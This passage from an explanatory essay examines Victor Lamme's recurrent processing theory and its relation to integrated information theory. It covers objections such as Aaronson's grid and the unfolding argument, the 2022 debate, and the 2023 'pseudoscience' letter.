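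Later evidence supports a link between the NMDA receptor and recurrence, but not a simple one. In *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing* (2025), Noorman and colleagues gave volunteers memantine, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, and recorded their brain activity while they viewed Kanizsa figures. The drug made the illusory shape easier to decode from the recordings, though only when people attended to the figure. It had little effect on the decoding of simpler features such as contrast. So the receptor does seem to influence perceptual integration. But if recurrence simply needed active NMDA receptors, the drug should have weakened the brain's response to the illusory shape, so the result doesn't support the idea that more NMDA activity means more experience.

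Even if the link were confirmed, the receptor would be a poor lower limit for consciousness, because two neurons can excite each other through NMDA receptors as well as through any others. Herzog and colleagues had already written that similar considerations apply to proposals based on NMDA synapses. Fruit flies have these receptors, so requiring them would not exclude flies, although Lamme may not want to exclude them. Learning would also be a poor lower limit, because an easily programmed network of two units can change the strength of its connections according to how often both are active.

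Whether a device could be conscious depends on whether the molecule matters in itself or only for what it does. If it matters in itself, no silicon chip is conscious, and Lamme has a firm boundary. But he describes RPT as a functionalist theory, and he writes in his summary for Mudrik and colleagues that the functions "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". A functionalist should accept any part that does the same job, including an artificial synapse that detects coincidences and learns from them, so the ingredient would add only a requirement that engineers could meet.

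Lamme might do better to base the limit on perceptual organisation, the function he wants RPT to explain. Two neurons with no features to group do not organise anything, and neither does the spinal cord, so a theory that required this function would exclude both. It might include many insects. It would also seem to include a computer program that divides a picture into objects and background, which would bring back the problem of devices.

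In the same joint paper, the neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests a different kind of limit. Perhaps only living systems can be conscious, he argues, because perception is rooted in regulating a body that has to stay alive. This would exclude the phone and the memory cell. Seth says the idea can't be tested yet, and it doesn't specify which living things could be conscious. The joint paper, published seven years after Lamme's review, still concludes that RPT has to specify what kind of recurrence, and how much, experience requires.

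### How proponents defend IIT

Proponents of IIT mostly do not look for a missing ingredient. Tononi and Koch (2015) describe consciousness as a fundamental property that comes in degrees and can occur in some very simple systems, but they deny that it is everywhere. A heap of sand is not conscious, because the grains do not form an integrated whole. A group of people is not conscious either. When two friends talk, each brain has far more integrated information than the pair does, so there are two conscious beings and no third one made up of the two.

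This answers a traditional objection to panpsychism, that it gives a mind to every arbitrary collection of objects. It does not rule out consciousness in the simple devices, and Tononi and Koch do not intend it to. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* presents this implication as an attraction of the theory. It suggests that single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*, and perhaps physical systems that never evolved, may have some experience, and calls this a "pleasing and parsimonious conclusion". Parsimony is an advantage, since a graded theory does not have to explain why experience appears suddenly at some level of complexity, but it is not evidence that a *Paramecium* feels anything.

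In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a harder problem for integrated information theory. He described a large square grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. As the grid grows, any line that divides it in half has to cross more connections, so adding gates raises its integrated information without limit. Under the theory, a big enough grid would be more conscious than a person, though it does nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Aaronson concluded that integrated information cannot be sufficient for consciousness.

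Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious and argued that Aaronson should revise his intuition. He gave the example of looking at a blank wall. Nothing happens and the viewer need not think about anything, yet the wall looks extended, with countless places that lie next to one another or inside larger regions. Tononi believes that grid-like areas at the back of the cortex account for this feeling of space. If a grid of neurons can do that, he saw no principled reason why a grid of gates could not. His colleagues have since developed the point into a research programme. Mudrik and colleagues report that Melanie Boly, who represented IIT in the debate, would consider it a problem for the theory if grid-like networks did not support spatial experience.

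The reply is consistent, and it connects a strange implication to something researchers can study in people. But a successful experiment would show only that grids in a living cortex contribute to the experience of space. Extending the result to a lifeless grid requires first accepting that causal structure is all that matters, which Aaronson disputes.

### The unfolding argument

Another objection applies to both IIT and RPT because it concerns recurrence itself. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) start from the mathematical fact that a feedforward network can give the same outputs for the same inputs as any recurrent network. For example, suppose the two switches copy each other for ten ticks. A row of eleven pairs of switches, in which each pair passes its states crosswise to the next, can do the same thing. The last pair ends up in the same state as the original two, but no signal travels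 back. This is called "unfolding" because each tick of the loop becomes a separate layer.

The loop has a Φ of at least 2, and the row as a whole has none. On a strict reading of RPT, too, the loop is a candidate for consciousness and the row is not. But someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell them apart. Doerig and colleagues argue that if a recurrent network explains what people report when a mask hides an image, some feedforward network explains the reports equally well, so the reports cannot show that recurrence is what matters. In a fuller version published in 2019, they argue that either the unfolded network is conscious too, and the theories are false, or it is not, and no experiment based on reports could establish the difference.

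A proponent of IIT can reply that consciousness was never a matter of behaviour, so two networks can behave identically and still differ in experience. Researchers can also look inside the brain. They know that human brains are recurrent, and they can test whether a person's experience changes when the recurrence does. No human brain could be the unfolded version of the network, which would need a new set of neurons for every time step. This is enough to defend the research on human brains, but it doesn't help with machines. Engineers could build both versions and would have to rely on the theory alone to judge which one was conscious.

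Lamme can reply differently because he is a functionalist. He can accept that the unfolded network would be conscious if it organised a scene the way a visual cortex does, and say that brains use recurrence because doing without it would take too many neurons. But then recurrence would not be essential to experience, only the method brains happen to use to produce it.

### Objections that separate the two theories

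Herzog and colleagues asked what happens if every small network is conscious and someone connects two of them. The result might be one mind, two, or several overlapping ones. IIT has a rule that the set of units with the highest φₛ excludes every set that overlaps with it, but RPT has no rule for this case. Mudrik and colleagues ask whether an exchange between the first two visual areas is enough for experience or whether it has to involve the whole visual system. They also ask how loops that close at different moments could combine into one scene. Dehaene made a related point in the debate, that if each sensory area has its own feedback loops, RPT seems to allow a separate stream of experience for each sense.

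The grid, however, is a problem only for IIT, because RPT requires signals that contribute to perception, and a grid of gates that organises no scene does not obviously qualify. IIT also has a practical difficulty that RPT does not have. IIT's rule for setting the boundary of a conscious system depends on values of φₛ that nobody can calculate exactly for a brain. Boly answered that exact values can be calculated for small systems and that approximations will be good enough for large ones. For now, proponents can calculate Φ exactly for two switches, whose experience nobody can check, but not for the brain of a person who could report what she sees.

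## The public record: what Lamme has said about integrated information theory

In *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, Lamme complained that IIT, GNWT and his own theory are all too simple. His other remarks about IIT are brief and mostly made while arguing about something else, so it takes some care to tell whether he is endorsing the theory, criticising it or only borrowing from it.

Mudrik and colleagues cite Lamme's 2010 article, "How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness", for his view that findings about the brain must be able to overrule some of people's intuitions about their own minds. Lamme defended this view in the 2022 debate by pointing to quantum physics, where experiments forced researchers to accept very strange claims. Stephen Fleming, who defends HOT, answered that strange claims may reveal something about reality in physics, but in the study of consciousness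 they may lead researchers away from what they wanted to explain.

This principle fits awkwardly with IIT's method, though it is not a verdict on IIT. Tononi relies on introspection for his axioms, while Lamme thinks people can sincerely deny seeing something they did see. The two positions are compatible, since a person could be wrong about whether she saw the red cups in the café and still be right that her experience formed a whole. Lamme himself relies on introspection when he calls the unity of visual experience an obvious hallmark that theories have to explain.

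In May 2019, 46 researchers wrote to the US National Institutes of Health about its neuroethics research plans, which cited IIT prominently. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, another defender of HOT, later published the letter on his blog (In Consciousness We Trust's *Open letter to NIH on Neuroethics Roadmap (BRAIN initiative) 2019* (2020)). The signatories accepted that human consciousness is associated with the complexity of active brain networks. They objected to extending this link to all physical systems, an idea they did not consider scientifically established or testable "at the moment".

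Dehaene, Naccache, Fleming, Block and Seth signed the letter, as did Simon van Gaal, who has published with Lamme. Lamme's name is not on the list. The letter made other claims that a researcher might reject, such as that studies should begin with humans because their subjective reports can reveal whether they are conscious. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of a researcher's opinion of IIT.

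### A rival explanation for one of the axioms

Lamme discussed IIT in his 2020 paper on visual functions. He used Seth's list of four properties of experience that a theory should help to explain. Experiences are both integrated and differentiated, they have a point of view, emotions and bodily states shape them, and they involve intention and agency. Lamme noted that the first property is an axiom at the heart of IIT. He wrote that it "seems to be fully explained" by the change from detecting visual features to organising them.

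Lamme thus agrees with Tononi that the unity of experience needs explaining, but he explains it without Φ. He doesn't say that IIT is false. If his explanation is right, though, proponents of IIT can no longer claim that only their theory accounts for this unity.

But the axiom covers more than Lamme's explanation does. A person in a kitchen may see a table, hear the fridge and smell coffee, all within one experience. Perceptual organisation can explain why the table's colour and shape go together, and perhaps why the whole visual scene is unified, but not why the sound and the smell belong to the same experience. Lamme suggests that emotion is combined with a perceived face through further recurrent signals, for example between visual areas and the amygdala. He could say something similar about hearing and smell, but he would then be relying on exchanges well beyond the visual areas, which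 he otherwise considers sufficient for seeing.

Lamme also cites IIT when he discusses how experiences have a point of view. He thinks perceptual organisation might generate this point of view, and mentions, without objecting, Haun and Tononi's proposal that areas with grid-like connections support the perception of space. But he adds that a point of view does little to explain why people see one stimulus and miss another, because the same "I" is present in both cases.

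In the same discussion, he criticizes how GNWT and HOT handle integration, but does not criticize IIT. This is at most weak evidence that he sympathizes with IIT, since the paper mainly argues against GNWT and HOT.

### The exchange with Hakwan Lau

In May 2020, Lau wrote on Twitter that scientists do not really take panpsychism seriously. Lamme challenged him to hold a poll. According to Lau's account on In Consciousness We Trust, Lamme turned out not to be a panpsychist. He called himself a "biopsychist" and said that a conscious creature must be made of biological material. He also thought that most living organisms, possibly all, are conscious. Lamme had apparently coined the word "biopsychist" for the occasion, but the philosopher Evan Thompson pointed out that it goes back at least to the biologist Ernst Haeckel in 1892.

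A second account, SelfAwarePatterns' *The issues with biopsychism* (2020), agrees with Lau's on the main points. According to SelfAwarePatterns, Lamme holds that all life is conscious, including plants and single-celled organisms. Both accounts are second-hand, although Lau took part in the exchange. Lau does not mention IIT, and SelfAwarePatterns mentions it only to argue that Koch is a prominent scientist who leans towards panpsychism.

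The exchange does not include Lamme's opinion of IIT, but the view he described conflicts with the theory. Under IIT, even the isolated pair of switches has some minimal experience, which Lamme's view rules out because the switches are not alive.

Biopsychism would also answer Lamme's 2018 question about the missing ingredient. If the ingredient is life, no circuit board is conscious, however its parts are connected. But Lau uses binocular rivalry to show that life cannot be the whole answer. Suppose one eye receives a picture of a cat and the other a picture of a monkey, and the person sees only the cat. The neurons representing the monkey are just as alive as those representing the cat. Lau thinks someone who holds that all living things are conscious would have to say that the neurons representing the monkey have their own experience, which the person does not feel.

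Lamme could avoid this by saying that only living things can be conscious and that recurrence determines what they experience. He would then have to explain what counts as recurrence in a plant or a bacterium, which has no visual areas to exchange signals.

Lau also considers a weaker version, in which only living things can be conscious but many are not. He asks why engineers who knew exactly what a biological mechanism does could not build an artificial part that does the same. Thompson and the philosopher Bryce Huebner persuaded him that there may be an answer. A mechanism might depend so closely on metabolism and survival that any successful copy would itself be more or less alive.

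This idea might also resolve an apparent inconsistency in Lamme's position. Lau reports that Lamme did not share Lau's kind of functionalism, on which any hardware running the right algorithms would be conscious. Five years later, Lamme's entry in the joint paper by Mudrik and colleagues listed RPT as functionalist. Mudrik and colleagues point out that functionalism need not be computational, so Lamme could consistently hold both positions if the relevant function is one that only living systems can perform. Alternatively, Lamme may have changed his mind, or he may separate the commitments of RPT from his personal views. His entry is more cautious than the biopsychism that Lau reports, since it extends the possibility of consciousness only as far as insects.

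### The 2022 debate

The debate took place in Amsterdam at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. Melanie Boly presented IIT, and Lamme, Dehaene and Fleming presented the theories they defend. Lamme grouped RPT with IIT as "back of the head" theories because they agree about anatomy. He directed his arguments from the unity and richness of vision at GNWT and HOT, and he neither defended nor attacked Φ.

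The table compares the two theories, using the summaries and discussion in the joint paper.

| | RPT, as Lamme presents it | IIT, as Boly presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of experience | Depends on functions such as perceptual organisation, which recurrent signals carry out in most brains | A structure of causes and effects, not a computation, function or process |
| Attention | Not necessary | Not necessary |
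| A stimulus that people miss through inattention | They consciously see it | They may experience some simple features without the category |
| Main focus of past experiments | What people are conscious of (97%) | Whether they are conscious at all (81%) |
| Evidence that would count against it | Experience without recurrence, or the relevant kind of recurrence without experience | Higher estimates of Φ during a generalised seizure, or at the scale of molecules than at the scale of neurons |

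The row on inattention shows the clearest disagreement between Lamme and Boly. In the café example, Lamme would say that the woman saw red cups on the counter. According to Boly's answer, the woman may have experienced some red and some curved edges without experiencing them as cups. Dehaene and Fleming would say that she saw neither the cups nor these features. Liad Mudrik and Lucia Melloni, who moderated the debate and wrote the discussion summary, call their overview selective. It includes Lamme's disputes with Dehaene and with Fleming, but no direct exchange between Lamme and Boly.

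The percentages in the table come from a database of 503 experiments and help explain why the two theories rarely conflict. Researchers have mostly tested RPT by showing images to awake people, and IIT by comparing conditions such as wakefulness and deep sleep.

Boly's evidence included a method of the second kind, the perturbational complexity index. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response is complex when people are awake and becomes brief, local and stereotyped in deep sleep. It is also complex during dreaming sleep and under the anaesthetic ketamine, when people can be conscious without responding. Boly describes the activity in the waking brain as complex and recurrent, and Lamme could accept that description without accepting anything else in IIT. The moderators note that these results are compatible with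 other theories, including GNWT.

A more decisive test would look for effects that only one of the theories predicts. IIT predicts that altering the connections between neurons should change an experience even if the neurons' activity barely changes. RPT does not predict this, because it holds that experience depends on the signals neurons actually exchange. Lamme suggested a different experiment, in which researchers would selectively block feedback with drugs or light-sensitive proteins and check whether experience survives. If it did, that would count against RPT and probably against IIT, since both theories hold that purely feedforward systems have no experience.

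### The accusation of pseudoscience

In June 2023, the first results of the Cogitate Consortium's test of IIT and GNWT received wide press coverage. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) also connects the publicity to a bet between the philosopher David Chalmers and Christof Koch, made in 1998 and settled that summer. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that 124 scholars posted a letter online on 15 September calling IIT pseudoscience. According to The Conversation, the press coverage seems to have prompted the letter.

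The signatories thought the theory was receiving undeserved attention, and said they had a duty to protect the public from "scientific misinformation". In a passage quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), they warned that if people came to regard the theory as proven, it could affect the treatment of coma patients and debates about AI sentience, stem cell research, animal testing and abortion.

These consequences are a good reason to want accurate public claims about IIT, but they are not evidence that the theory is unscientific. A theory with disturbing implications for medicine might still be true and testable.

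Some of the objections came from people who do not accept IIT. One, writing in Medical Xpress, had criticised the theory but had little doubt that it is a leading theory of consciousness. In a collection of reactions compiled by Venugopal, Seth agreed that IIT should face criticism but thought the letter did not justify so serious an accusation. *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, a defence of IIT in The Intrinsic Perspective, criticises the letter for being only a few paragraphs long and having about ten times as many signatories as citations. According to Daily Nous, other critics of the letter feared that the word "pseudoscience" would damage the reputation of the whole field.

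In 2025, the critics published a more formal case in *Nature Neuroscience*. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz, Cheng and many co-authors) argues that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are "untestable even in principle". This is a much stronger claim than the one in the 2019 letter, whose signatories said only that IIT's extension to all physical systems was not testable at the time, a problem that better methods could solve.

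In the 2022 debate, Boly had already responded to the charge that the theory is untestable. Among other things, she pointed to predictions about the loss of consciousness and the neural basis of experiences such as space and time. She said the theory would face a serious challenge if approximations of Φ rose during a seizure in which the person lost consciousness.

Her answer shows that parts of IIT can fail a test, but not whether a failure would refute the theory's core. In the joint paper, Mudrik and Melloni observe that experiments have so far tested the theory's proposals about the brain but have not measured Φ itself. They add that proponents of all five theories have a lot of freedom to adjust their claims when results are unfavourable.

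Lamme has a stake in this argument whatever he thinks of IIT. Adrien Doerig and Michael Herzog, who co-wrote the 2025 commentary, had used the unfolding argument against both IIT and Lamme's own theory, RPT. If a theory is unscientific because no report could confirm its claims about unreported experience, then Lamme's claim that people see what they fail to notice faces a similar objection. He can answer that theorists may also compare how much their theories explain, but proponents of IIT can give the same answer.

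### Did Lamme take a side?

Lamme does not appear to be an author of the 2025 commentary. The University of Plymouth's entry for *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* lists the authors alphabetically, and his name is missing from its place between Sze Chai Kwok and Renzo Lanfranco. Whether he was one of the 124 people who signed the 2023 letter remains unclear, because the two groups may not be identical. No statement by him about the letter or the commentary has been found in Dutch or English.

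Lamme's signature on the 2023 letter would be strong evidence that he rejects IIT as science, but its absence would not be evidence that he accepts the theory. Seth signed the 2019 letter questioning whether IIT's broader claims were testable, but publicly objected to the 2023 letter. Researchers may also not sign because they dislike open letters or because nobody asked them.

Lamme's part in the joint paper doesn't reveal a position either. The paper cites the critics' argument that parts of IIT may be untestable, but its final section also includes a warning that refuting theories prematurely could hold back their development, which might be read as a rebuke to those critics. Its authors include both Boly, who defends the theory, and Fleming, who co-wrote the 2025 commentary against it.
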